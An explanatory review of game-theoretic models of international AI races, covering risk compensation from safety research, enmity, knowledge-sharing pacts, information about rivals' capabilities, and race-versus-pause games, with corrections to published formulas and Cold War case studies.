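Risk compensation is the tendency people sometimes have to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. It usually cancels only part of the benefit, as with seatbelts and bicycle helmets, according to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. In Stafford and colleagues' model, it can cancel all of the benefit or more, because a state that switches to a stronger version of the technology also puts pressure on its rival.

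In their main illustration, one state starts ahead. The weaker version ends the race 50% of the time and the stronger one 95% of the time. They hold δ₁ at 5% and vary δ₀, the risk of deploying the strongest version available. The table gives the risk of disaster over the whole race, again calculated by solving the model for their values.

| Risk of the strongest version, δ₀ | e = 0.3 | e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
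| 40% | 4% | 8% |
| 32% | 4% | 11% |
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 18% | 9% | 19% |
| 15% | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 11% | 11% |

Suppose safety research lowers δ₀ from 25% to 15%. If e is 0.6, the states were already deploying their strongest versions, and the risk falls from 27% to 16%. If e is 0.3, the same research raises the risk from 4% to 16%.

At e = 0.3 and δ₀ = 25%, both states wait while one is ahead, and they deploy only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. When δ₀ drops to 18%, they would use their strongest versions in a tie. The leader now has more to fear from a tie, so it deploys its weaker version immediately. When δ₀ drops below about 17%, both states deploy their strongest version from the start. Further safety advances consistently reduce the risk only below this threshold. But cutting δ₀ to 6% still leaves a risk of 6.4%, which is higher than when the strongest version was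 too dangerous to use.

At e = 0.6, the point below which every advance helps is about 31%. Safety research is therefore more likely to help in a bitter race, where the states have little caution left to give up. The bitter race is still at least as risky as the milder one in every row of the table.

These are also the best cases. At e = 0.3 and δ₀ = 18%, the model has a second equilibrium, where the risk is 19% instead of 9%. In that equilibrium, the laggard gambles and the leader uses its strongest version, partly to win before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard holds back, the leader prefers its weaker version. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do.

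It is unclear how seriously to take the outright increase in risk, because it depends on states choosing from a small menu of versions, where a slight change in δ₀ can make a state jump from one to another. Modeling Cooperation describes a related model by Trager, Bova and colleagues, in which developers choose along a curve that trades safety against performance. In that model, competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough, but Modeling Cooperation considers an actual increase in risk an edge case that is very unlikely in practice. The partial loss of benefit is the more robust finding. In both models, safety advances help most reliably when developers already use the most powerful systems they can build.

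Stafford and colleagues give autonomous weapons as a possible example. Major powers have held back from fielding fully autonomous weapons for fear of terrible mistakes, but a modest improvement in reliability might persuade them to go ahead while the risk was still large. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety results until those results would reduce the danger substantially.

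They also suggest making the weaker version safer, so that states prefer it to the stronger one. This can also cause risk compensation. At e = 0.3 and δ₀ = 25%, cutting δ₁ from 5% to 2% lowers the risk of the race only from 3.7% to 3.2%, because a leader that had been waiting now deploys the weaker version.

### Enmity in one direction only

The effect of most parameters in the model depends on the others. For example, a smaller gap, a safer technology or a more capable laggard can raise the risk of disaster in some races and lower it in others. Stafford and colleagues say that enmity, however, raises the risk whenever it has an effect. This is because a state's only reason to cut corners is that it minds losing.

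Changes in enmity often have no effect on the risk. In the table of gambling laggards, the risk is practically the same at e = 0.2 and e = 0.7, but it jumps once e rises above 0.79. A government that reduced enmity from 0.7 to 0.5 would see no benefit in that race, while a small reduction from 0.8 could remove most of the risk.

The claim applies to the safest equilibrium when e is below 1. It also assumes that states respond only to the current state of the race, so they can't promise restraint in return for restraint or punish a rival for breaking a promise.

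### A pact to share knowledge

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a race in which such promises are possible. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons. In the equivalent pact for AI, the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard stops pursuing the most powerful kind of AI.

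In each period, a state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery. An ordinary discovery benefits a state in every later period, and the benefit is larger if the other state doesn't have it. Any new discovery might turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race. From then on, the winner receives a benefit in every period and the loser suffers a loss. Research sometimes causes an accident that harms both states, but a discovery that the leader has tested and shared carries no such risk.

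Under the pact, only the leader does research. Each time it discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery, which keeps the gap constant. When it reaches transformative AI, it keeps that for itself. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the pact ends permanently and both act as they would have without it. The laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research, the leader is sure to win, and both suffer fewer accidents.

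A very large lead is the best condition for such a deal only when ordinary discoveries are worth little. A laggard that is far enough behind then stops racing, sometimes even without a deal. When ordinary discoveries are worth more, the laggard would keep researching however far behind it was. A deal then requires the leader to be worried enough to share and the laggard to be discouraged enough to accept.

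Stafford and Trager's example expresses all values as multiples of the cost of one period of research. An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period, winning is worth 1 per period, and losing is worth −4. Research produces a discovery 40% of the time, and one discovery in ten is transformative. The pact holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one ahead, the laggard prefers to race. If the leader is three or more ahead, it prefers to keep its discoveries and risk losing the race.

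If the penalty for losing is 1 instead of 4, the pact fails at every gap. The laggard would accept the pact even when close behind, but the leader no longer fears the race enough to share anything. In general, the pact needs a middle-sized gap when discoveries come quickly, ordinary ones are moderately valuable, few are likely to be transformative, and winning matters a great deal. If ordinary discoveries are too valuable, the pact fails at every gap.

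Higher stakes can therefore make peace possible in this model, which complicates the claim that enmity always does harm. The model has no parameter e, but a bigger difference between winning and losing corresponds to a higher e if the harm from a disaster stays the same. A bigger difference gives a state more reason to cut corners in the earlier model, but here it can also give the leader a reason to keep the peace by making concessions to its rival. The example doesn't show that hostility is useful on balance, because states in it don't choose a safety level and accidents are recurring losses rather than a single disaster.

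#### Cheating and payment

The basic version assumes that each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager also let the laggard research in secret and, in a separate version, let the leader hide its discoveries. In that version, the leader shares one discovery on a fixed schedule, and the pact can collapse if a run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing new to share. Both kinds of secrecy rule out some pacts, but others survive. A laggard may not want to cheat if transformative AI is far off, or if an accident would do serious harm and expose its research.

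Like Emery-Xu and colleagues, Stafford and Trager argue that information about conduct can help when agreements are possible. They also expect that knowing a rival's position will do less harm for now than in the 2013 model, because states don't yet know what transformative AI will require.

The leader could pay the laggard money instead of sharing knowledge, and in some cases only a money deal works. But while the laggard takes the money and does no research, the gap grows until the laggard is too far behind to resume the race, and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before then, and a leader that foresees the laggard's move will stop paying even earlier, so the deal can fail at the outset. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a return to the race. The windfall clause has a problem similar to the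 money deal's once a firm has won.

#### The nuclear precedent

Stafford and Trager's real-world example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Countries without the bomb objected to a permanent divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. American intelligence had judged that several of these countries could build a bomb within a decade. The superpowers then added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

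The case fits the model because the superpowers made concessions to rivals that were close enough to matter. Its lesson about sharing is less clear. Stafford and Trager cite the historian Dane Swango, who denies that the United States had committed to helping countries that gave up the bomb. They also cite evidence that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, although countries that signed the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. Alliances that offered nuclear protection gave some countries another reason not to seek weapons. The treaty also came after the bomb, when everyone knew what the forbidden technology was. An AI pact would have to define what was forbidden before anyone had built transformative AI, and ordinary discoveries might bring the laggard closer to it.

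## The Emery-Xu, Park and Trager model: knowledge of rivals when luck matters

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of the 2013 model, with two states as the competitors, but the state with the better performance (its capability minus its safety) no longer always wins. It is only more likely to win.

### Decisiveness

A state wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where the lead is its performance minus its rival's, and m is decisiveness. Economists call this a logistic contest and use similar rules to study races for patents. The table gives the better performer's chance of winning.

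| Decisiveness m | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.2 | Lead of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 55% | 62% |
| 5 | 62% | 73% | 92% |
| 20 | 88% | 98% | over 99% |

At m = 0, performance makes no difference. As m grows without limit, the 2013 rule returns.

The value of m depends on how the technology is built. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) discuss the case of AI in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft of the same work. If developers can reach transformative AI by running known algorithms on more computing power, a small lead may settle the race, and m is high. If they still have to find the right algorithm among many candidates, a weaker team might find it first, and m is low. In the published article, which covers dangerous military technologies in general, they expect m to be high when a new technology refines an old one.

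### Safety when the laggard can win

Luck changes what a small cut in safety gains. If a state wins with probability p, a cut of ε raises that probability by about mp(1 − p)ε. The rise is largest in an even race, where it is mε/4, and close to zero when one side is almost sure to win. As in the 2013 model, the cut also makes the state's own victory more dangerous, at a cost of pε. Gain and cost balance when

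s − (1 − e)t = 1 ÷ (m(1 − p)),

where s is the state's safety and t is its rival's.

**Public information.** When both states know both capabilities, each has to satisfy this condition, unless it is already at full safety. Two equally capable states then choose

s = 2/(me),

or full safety if me is 2 or less. In the 2013 model, they would take no precautions at all.

In the earlier example, the states have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and an enmity (e) of 0.5. At m = 5, the leader's safety is 0.89, the laggard's is 0.78, and the leader wins 60% of the time. At m = 20, their safety levels drop to 0.38 and 0.25, and the leader wins 80% of the time. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches Δ/e (0.4 here), the safest of the 2013 model's equilibria.

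As m grows, the risk of disaster for this pair rises from 15% at m = 5 to 64% at m = 20 and about 67% at m = 50, then falls back towards its limit of 60%. At m = 50 the laggard wins 8% of the time, and the leader keeps its safety a little below 0.4 to guard against losing. Emery-Xu and colleagues saw a similar mild decline in their simulations once m passed 20. For public information, they therefore prove only that a race without luck is more dangerous than one that luck decides entirely.

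**No information.** States that know nobody's capability all choose the same safety,

s = 1/(2eA),

or full safety if that is lower. A is the average of mp(1 − p) over all the capabilities the two might have. As luck disappears, A approaches 1/µ and the formula becomes the 2013 one for two teams, µ/(2e). With µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, safety is 0.8 without luck, 0.89 at m = 10, and full at m = 4.

**Private information.** For a state that knows only its own capability, x, Emery-Xu and colleagues give the formula

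s(x) = (area under Fᵉ up to x) ÷ F(x)ᵉ.

F(x) is the chance that the rival's capability, after adding a random amount for luck, is below x. More capable states choose more safety, as in the 2013 model. Without luck, the formula reduces to the earlier x/(1 + e), but with luck it has a flaw that affects the article's main result.

### Close rivals relax less than distant ones

Revealing capabilities can raise or lower safety. States that discover a wide gap between them have little reason to cut safety, since a small cut by either would seldom change the winner, but states that discover they are close have a strong reason to do so. The table gives the risk of disaster for pairs of states with e = 0.5 that know each other's capabilities.

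| Decisiveness m | Equal capabilities | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| 10 | 60% | 51% | 15% |
| 20 | 80% | 64% | 17% |
| No luck | 100% | 60% | 0% |

Luck weakens both effects. Without it, disaster is certain when rivals are equal and impossible when they are half a point apart. At m = 5, the risks in these two cases differ by only 15 percentage points. A little luck raises the risk for the unequal rivals, because the leader can no longer count on winning and the less careful laggard sometimes wins.

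Whether openness helps on average depends on how often each kind of pair occurs and on what the states would have done without knowing. The second is harder to calculate because a state with private information has to allow for every rival it might face.

### The revised ranking

Emery-Xu and colleagues report that having no information is never riskier than having private information. They find that whether public information is safer than private information depends on m. At µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is safer when m is below about 6 and riskier above that. They conclude that the information hazard in the 2013 model, where openness about capabilities raises the risk, appears only in highly decisive races.

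In the table, the private and public figures at m = 4 and m = 7 come from Emery and colleagues' draft, and the rest follow from the formulas. (The draft labels its figures e = 0.2, but the public ones match e = 0.9.)

| Decisiveness m | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 36% | 31% |
| 7 | 7% | 45% | 47% |
| No luck | 20% | 49% | 49% |

The hazard is small even where it appears. At these values of µ and e, the 2013 formulas give almost exactly the same risk for private and public information, so the difference that appears above m = 6 shrinks to almost nothing as luck disappears.

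Emery-Xu and colleagues print a condition for races without luck that contains a mistaken cube. The figures in the table don't use this condition, so the error doesn't affect them. The cube appears in the 2022 draft, their August 2023 preprint and the journal version.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager explain the switch by two effects of a fall in m. Laggards win more often, which is dangerous because they are less careful, but all states gain less from cutting corners and so take more precautions. They argue that the second effect is stronger with public information, because performances end up nearly equal and a leader's chance of winning therefore falls quickly as m falls. This step doesn't work, because two states with equal performance each have a 50% chance at every m. The article calculates a rate of m/4, but that is how fast a state's chance rises with its own performance, not with m.

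### A flaw in the private-information formula

A more serious problem appears when µ shrinks to zero. Every state then has the same capability, so there is nothing left to know or hide. The three information conditions become the same game and should give the same safety level. With e = 1, the formulas for no information and public information both give 2/m, but the private-information formula gives about 1.39/m.

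The formula mishandles luck. More capable states spend part of their advantage on safety, so states differ less in performance than in capability. Luck acts on performance, but the formula adds it to capability and then compresses the total, which shrinks luck along with the differences in capability. This makes cutting safety look more effective than it is, so the formula has states cut safety too much. The error disappears as m grows without limit, because the role of luck also shrinks to zero.

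The 2022 draft has a related mistake in the no-information case, where it counts luck twice and gives identical rivals a safety of 3/(me) instead of 2/(me). The journal version corrects that formula but leaves the private-information formula unchanged.

The correction changes which information condition is safer at µ = 1.44, e = 0.9 and m = 4. An approximate numerical solution of the private-information race gives a risk of about 23%, compared with 31% under public information. The published formula gives 36% for private information, and the article reports that public information is safer at this value of m.

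In some races the switch goes the other way, and luck makes private information safer than public. With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk without luck is 42% with public information and 56% with private. When luck matters, at m = 5, the risk is about 11% with public information and about 7% with private. Without luck, private information is dangerous partly because scores bunch together, so a tiny cut in safety takes a state past many possible rivals. With luck, small differences in score matter less, so the same cut gains much less.

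These two examples don't settle the ranking for every µ, e and m. But when differences in capability are small compared with luck, and the states are below full safety, an approximate solution of the same equations shows that private information is safer than public at every enmity above 0 and up to 1. The claim that openness becomes safer as luck grows is therefore wrong in at least part of the model's range and unproven elsewhere. Ignorance was still the safest condition in both examples, with no risk at all, so that part of the 2013 result seems better supported.

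#### What this does to the advice

The draft and the article both recommend matching openness to decisiveness. Emery and colleagues suggest that laboratories or states could reduce the risk by obscuring how well they are doing if scaling up known methods would produce transformative AI. If the route is still unclear, Emery and colleagues favour sharing information about capabilities. The article likewise recommends openness early in research and secrecy in the final stages for technologies in general.

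With the formula corrected, the model no longer supports the case for early openness. The benefits for trust and preparation that Bostrom describes might still support it, but the model does not include them.

The advice about decisiveness is better supported. In the examples, much more luck meant much less danger in every information condition. One odd consequence, according to the draft, is that unpredictable progress, which worried Bostrom, may be safer in a race than steady progress because developers gain less by taking risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that states act on their beliefs about decisiveness. If hype persuades a government that progress will be quick and certain, the government will cut corners that the real odds wouldn't justify. They also suggest studying races in which states disagree about m. A government that thought the outcome depended mostly on luck might still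 cut its safety if it expected its rival to think otherwise.

The draft also claimed that ignorance is never riskier than public knowledge, and supported this with graphs for a few extreme values of e and µ. The article no longer states the claim as a general result.

### When the loser is dangerous too

In the basic model, only the winner's safety matters. But a state that loses the race can also cause an accident while testing the technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, which came from a biological weapons laboratory, not from use of the weapon. They extend the model so that overall safety is a weighted average, with weight γ on the winner's safety and 1 − γ on the loser's. The basic model sets γ to 1. At γ = 0.5, the two states' safety levels count equally.

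Emery-Xu and colleagues relate γ to how AI might arrive. If one team suddenly finds an algorithm that takes it far ahead, the others' systems are still weak and γ is close to 1. If progress is gradual, the losers also have powerful systems by the end, and γ is closer to 0.5.

Sharing the responsibility makes every state less careful. When a state wins, only the fraction γ of its caution counts. When it loses, the remaining 1 − γ counts, but it protects a rival's victory, which is worth only 1 − e. With no information, equilibrium safety is therefore the earlier formula multiplied by

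γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e).

At µ = 1.44, e = 0.9 and m = 5, states with no information run a risk of 1% if only the winner matters and 46% if both matter equally. When e is close to zero, the multiplier is close to 1 and moving from the first case to the second makes hardly any difference, because a state that doesn't mind losing is willing to protect its rival's success.

Pollution follows a similar pattern. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite research that found states had cut sulphur emissions much more than nitrogen oxide emissions since 1985, because more of the benefit from cutting sulphur goes to the state that makes the cuts.

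With private or public information, the risk is also higher because the loser's choices now affect it, and the loser is usually the less capable state, which tends to take fewer precautions. In the simulations, moving weight from the winner to the loser raised the risk in all three information conditions. The basic model may therefore understate the danger of a race in which several developers have powerful AI before anyone wins.

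### Enmity matters sooner in decisive races

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more enmity never makes states safer in any of the three information conditions, so luck doesn't change the direction of enmity's effect. Luck does change how much enmity a race can tolerate.

Two equally capable states with public information face no risk until their enmity, e, exceeds 2/m, which is 0.4 at m = 5 and 0.1 at m = 20. If the states build trust and reduce their enmity from 1 to 0.5, the risk falls from 60% to 20% at m = 5, but only from 90% to 80% at m = 20.

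A given level of enmity produces more risk when the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. If the two states' precautions count equally, the risk at m = 5 is 80% for e = 1 and 40% for e = 0.5. The 40% figure is twice the risk at that enmity when only the winner's precautions matter. In the published simulations, risk also rises steeply at low enmity when m is high, γ is low, or both.

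### States that mind disaster less

In the basic model, both states consider a disaster equally bad. In another extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues let some states mind it less than others. They are thinking of autocracies, because research on war has found that democracies take more care to avoid casualties. The less states mind a disaster on average, the lower the expected safety of the race.

Caring less about disaster is the same as having more enmity. If a state with enmity e = 0.4 starts to care half as much about disaster, its e doubles to 0.8.

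Suppose two equally capable states know each other's capabilities and m is 10. If both have e = 0.4, each chooses a safety of 0.5. If both have e = 0.8, each chooses 0.25. If a careful state (e = 0.4) races a careless one (e = 0.8), the careful state lowers its safety to about 0.36 and the careless one raises its safety to about 0.32. The careful state cuts back because its rival's victory is now more dangerous, and so worth less to it. The careless state can take a few more precautions because its rival is also holding back. The risk of disaster is about 66%, compared with 50% for two careful states and 75% for two careless ones.

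Emery-Xu and colleagues say that a democracy would therefore take fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. But the link between democracy and caution is an assumption, and their leading example fits it poorly, because the United States tested an atomic bomb while some of its physicists still worried about igniting the atmosphere.

### Four races from the Cold War

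Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects of information with four historical cases, sorted by what the states knew and how far behind the laggard was. The last column gives their judgement of how much risk the laggard took.

| Case | Information | Gap | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile race of the 1950s | Private | Large | High |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Public | Large | Low |
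| Space race | Public | Small | High |
| South Africa's nuclear weapons | Private | Small | Low |

In the missile race, the United States wrongly believed it was far behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues say in their preprint that Soviet leaders knew they were ahead and so built more slowly, as the model would predict for a leader. Yet by 1961 the Soviet Union had a tenth as many missiles as the United States. In the published article, they instead say that the Soviet Union hoped boasting would persuade the Americans to give up, but the bluff backfired. Because the model can fit both accounts, neither gives it much support. The case also involves a false belief about who was ahead, which neither this model nor the 2013 one includes.

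The article argues that the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revealed that the space race was close. President Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent, but he gave it priority after Sputnik. An American test failed in December, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January 1958. The United States did hurry once it knew more. But Khrushchev's boast about missiles came in the same month as Sputnik, and the same two countries were competing in closely related technology. The article classes the missile race as private with a large gap and the space race as public with a small one, and a historian could reasonably class them differently.

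South Africa hid its nuclear programme from 1971 until it dismantled its weapons in 1990 and 1991. It assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990. Its secrecy set off no race, which Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute to rivals not knowing how far behind they were. It is hard to see which rivals were close to South Africa, since the superpowers were far ahead and the article names no neighbour that was near to building a bomb. South Africa also had reason to fear that discovery could bring isolation or retaliation, a motive for secrecy that the model leaves out.

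The treaty case has a similar difficulty. According to the article, countries such as Argentina and Brazil could build nuclear weapons but don't, because everyone can see that they would be far behind. They also receive civilian technology for complying and risk punishment for violations, and either alone might explain their restraint. North Korea went ahead despite an equally visible gap, which the article attributes to high enmity. Without a separate measure of enmity, that explanation could fit any exception.

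None of the four cases provides a measure of safety in the model's sense. The missile race produced more missiles, the space race produced faster launches, and South Africa's programme produced a small secret arsenal. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the space race was probably less risky overall than many other technology races. They chose one case for each combination of information and gap to illustrate the model.

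Emery-Xu, Park and Trager use the atomic bomb to illustrate decisiveness, but it also comes closer to a trade-off between speed and safety. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast accurately how long the work would take. Spending on the Manhattan Project rose to 0.4% of American output by 1944, and the project went ahead with its first test despite fears that it might ignite the atmosphere.

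The model predicts this if m rose between 1940 and 1942. But the United States also entered the war in December 1941, which would have raised its enmity towards Germany at about the same time, so the two causes can't be separated in this case. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project went on taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose, whereas in the model a state that no longer fears its rival's victory should become more careful.

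## Models with a choice between racing and pausing

The models discussed so far let competitors choose among many safety levels or several versions of a technology. Political debate about AI more often concerns a simpler choice between racing and pausing, and some recent models include only those two options. Their results mostly match one of two classic games.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both paused. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) traces the game to the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who developed it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each gains by betraying the other, whether or not the other talks, so both talk and end up worse off than if neither had.

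In a stag hunt, each side does best by matching the other. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers the stag if the other will help, but catches nothing by hunting it alone. In an AI race, pausing is like hunting the stag, and racing is like hunting the rabbit. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria, and both sides prefer mutual pausing. Writers on AI also call this game a trust dilemma or a coordination game.

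The earlier example of two equally capable teams, each careful or hasty, was a prisoner's dilemma at an enmity (e) of 0.6 and a stag hunt at 0.2. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state will break a pause treaty even if it is certain that its rival will comply, so the treaty needs penalties. In a stag hunt, a state has no reason to cheat if it trusts its rival to comply, but it needs grounds for that trust.

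Modellers use "pause" in two senses. In some models, both sides take every precaution but one of them still builds the AI, so a state can lose the race while pausing, and the fear of losing can break the pause. In others, nobody builds the AI during a pause, so neither side can lose the race.

### Pausing when someone still wins

In Roussel and colleagues' equations, a pause is a race at full safety, though they describe it as a moratorium on superintelligence. A state that pauses has a safety (s) of 1, a state that races has 0.85, and one of the two states always wins. They base the 15% risk from racing on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to a disaster on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

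A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if it loses safely and −C if there is a catastrophe, so enmity is W ÷ (1 + C). The chance of winning follows the same logistic rule as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, with a parameter σ in place of 1/m. Two equal states that make the same choice each win half the time. If only one races, it wins 82% of the time when σ is 0.1.

Roussel and colleagues state their thresholds as values of C. In terms of e, a state facing a rival that pauses will also pause if

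e ≤ (1 − s) ÷ [r(1 − exp(−B))],

and a state facing a rival that races will pause if

e ≤ (1 − s) ÷ [rs(exp(B) − 1)].

Here r is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and B is (1 − s)/σ. For equal states at σ = 0.1, the two limits are about 0.39 and 0.10. Above 0.39, racing is the only stable outcome and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.10 and 0.39, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, as in a stag hunt. Below 0.10, only pausing is stable. If W is 1, the catastrophe's C must be at least 1.6 for mutual pausing to be stable, and at least about 8.9 for it to be the only stable outcome.

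Unequal states can also reach an outcome in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. The table shows the levels of e that lead to each outcome at σ = 0.1, using Roussel and colleagues' names for the outcomes.

| Gap Δ | Safe Harmony: both pause | Trust: both pause or both race | Subversion: only the laggard races | Preemption: both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.39 | never | above 0.39 |
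| 0.1 | below 0.19 | 0.19 to 0.26 | never | above 0.26 |
| 0.2 | below 0.22 | never | 0.22 to 0.43 | above 0.43 |
| 0.3 | below 0.20 | never | above 0.20 | never |

A laggard is harder to keep in a pause than an equal. It would seldom win a safe race, so racing puts few safe wins at risk. At a gap of 0.3, racing while the leader pauses raises the laggard's chance of winning from 5% to 18%. The leader still pauses, because it will probably win anyway and racing would only make its victory more dangerous. The risk of disaster is then about 3%, compared with 15% if both raced. Salib (2026) similarly argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that fixes it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to use threats to encourage a deal that binds both sides.

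#### Luck, ignorance and small violations

Doubling σ to 0.2 makes pausing easier. For equal states, a mutual pause is then the only stable outcome up to an e of about 0.32, and it remains possible up to about 0.57. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence and what it would take. But in their formula one state always wins, so a larger σ only makes the winner harder to predict, as luck does in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

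Roussel and colleagues' model assumes that both states know the gap exactly, so it doesn't represent ignorance of the rival. They leave that to future work, but they expect such ignorance to make a moratorium stable in more cases, as the 2013 model would suggest.

Their equations support this in at least one case. Suppose the two states' capabilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, neither state knows either capability, and σ is 0.1. A state that races while the other pauses then raises its chance of winning from 50% to only 63%, because in many races the states are too far apart for the extra speed to matter. A mutual pause is stable up to an e of about 0.74, and it is the only stable outcome up to about 0.52. States that know the gap can't sustain a mutual pause when e is above 0.39, whatever the gap is.

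Limiting states to two choices, racing or pausing, widens the range of conditions under which they can pause. A state that breaks the pause must accept a 15% risk of disaster. If it could instead cut safety by a tiny amount, as it can in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, equal states at σ = 0.1 would stay at full safety only up to an e of 0.2. That model also has a single equilibrium when both states know the gap, so it has no stag hunt in that case. Roussel and colleagues defend the two-way choice as closer to how governments decide. This is reasonable for signing a treaty but less so for keeping one, since a state might cheat a little.

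They also argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, which would lower e and make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence includes the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit that November, and several opinion polls. These show that more people are worried, but the model depends on what governments believe. President Trump dismissed the danger in September 2026, which suggests that public concern hasn't yet changed the US government's beliefs.

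### Pausing when nobody builds

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, models a pause in which nobody builds superintelligence. If both sides pause, nothing changes and each gets a payoff of 0. If only one side builds, it either wins safely or causes a disaster. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, and the chance of disaster is the same as if only one had built.

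Suppose a safe win is worth 1 and a disaster −9. With a 20% chance of disaster, a state that builds while its rival pauses expects 0.8 − 1.8, or −1. It does better to keep the pause and get 0. In general, a mutual pause is stable if the chance of disaster is greater than

value of winning ÷ (value of winning + harm from disaster),

which is 10% here. Below that level the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a stag hunt.

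The value of losing doesn't appear in this condition because a state considering whether to break a mutual pause compares its own attempt to build the AI with the world as it is, and neither involves a rival winning. A mutual pause can therefore be stable even if e is above 1. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, each state might lose during the pause, so the comparison includes the harm from losing.

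A state that would be harmed more by losing needs more assurance that its rival will pause. With a 20% chance of disaster and a loss valued at −1 (e = 0.2), a state whose rival builds expects −2.6 from pausing and −1.8 from building, so building is better by 0.8. If the rival pauses, building is worse by 1. Pausing is therefore the better choice if the probability that the rival will pause is above 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or 0.44. If the state values a loss at −9, as badly as a disaster (e = 1), building is better by 4 when the rival builds, and the required probability rises to 0.80.

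The table gives the required probability for other chances of disaster.

| Chance of disaster | Losing valued at −1 | Losing valued at −9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | no probability is enough | no probability is enough |
| 12% | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.11 | 0.38 |

Enmity has a similar effect in Roussel and colleagues' model. For equal states at σ = 0.1, increasing enmity (e) from 0.2 to 0.35 raises the required probability from 0.31 to 0.85, although a mutual pause is stable at both levels.

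In a stag hunt, restraint is rational only for a state that trusts its rival enough. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, describe mutual restraint as the rational choice for both the United States and China without stating this condition. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, includes it, arguing that each side needs enough confidence that the other is constrained too. She thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide that confidence without friendship between the two governments.

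The post's assumption about risk favours pausing. A state that builds alone could take more precautions than one in a race. If its chance of causing a disaster were 8% instead of 20%, building alone would be worth 0.92 − 0.72, or 0.2, and the state would break the pause even if it trusted its rival completely. However, a secret project might be more dangerous than an open one, since fewer people could check it.

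*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a pause that shares features with both kinds. The United States and China stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. Under the plan, they pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Both gain from the lower risk and the savings on development, and neither gives up its share of strategic control. But each is still tempted to advance in secret, and mutual racing is also an equilibrium. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheated would need less and less time to reach the frontier.

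### Racing when winning has negative expected value

In the example with a 20% chance of disaster, a state that builds alone expects to be worse off than if nobody had built. But if it is sure that its rival will build, it does better to build too, because it can't escape the danger by stopping. Several models produce this result in different ways.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, illustrate this with a United States that sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control (e = 1). It therefore builds, accepting a 10% risk to human survival to avoid a 20% risk to its own survival. It would hold back only if the chance of China building fell below 10%. Katzke and Futerman still think that far-from-perfect verification could be enough,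 because the required confidence falls as mutual racing becomes worse relative to mutual restraint. This isn't always true. In the LessWrong example, lowering the value of losing from −1 to −9 makes mutual racing much worse (−5 instead of −1.8) but raises the required confidence from 44% to 80%. The required confidence falls if racing while the other state pauses becomes worse, and rises if being left behind becomes worse.

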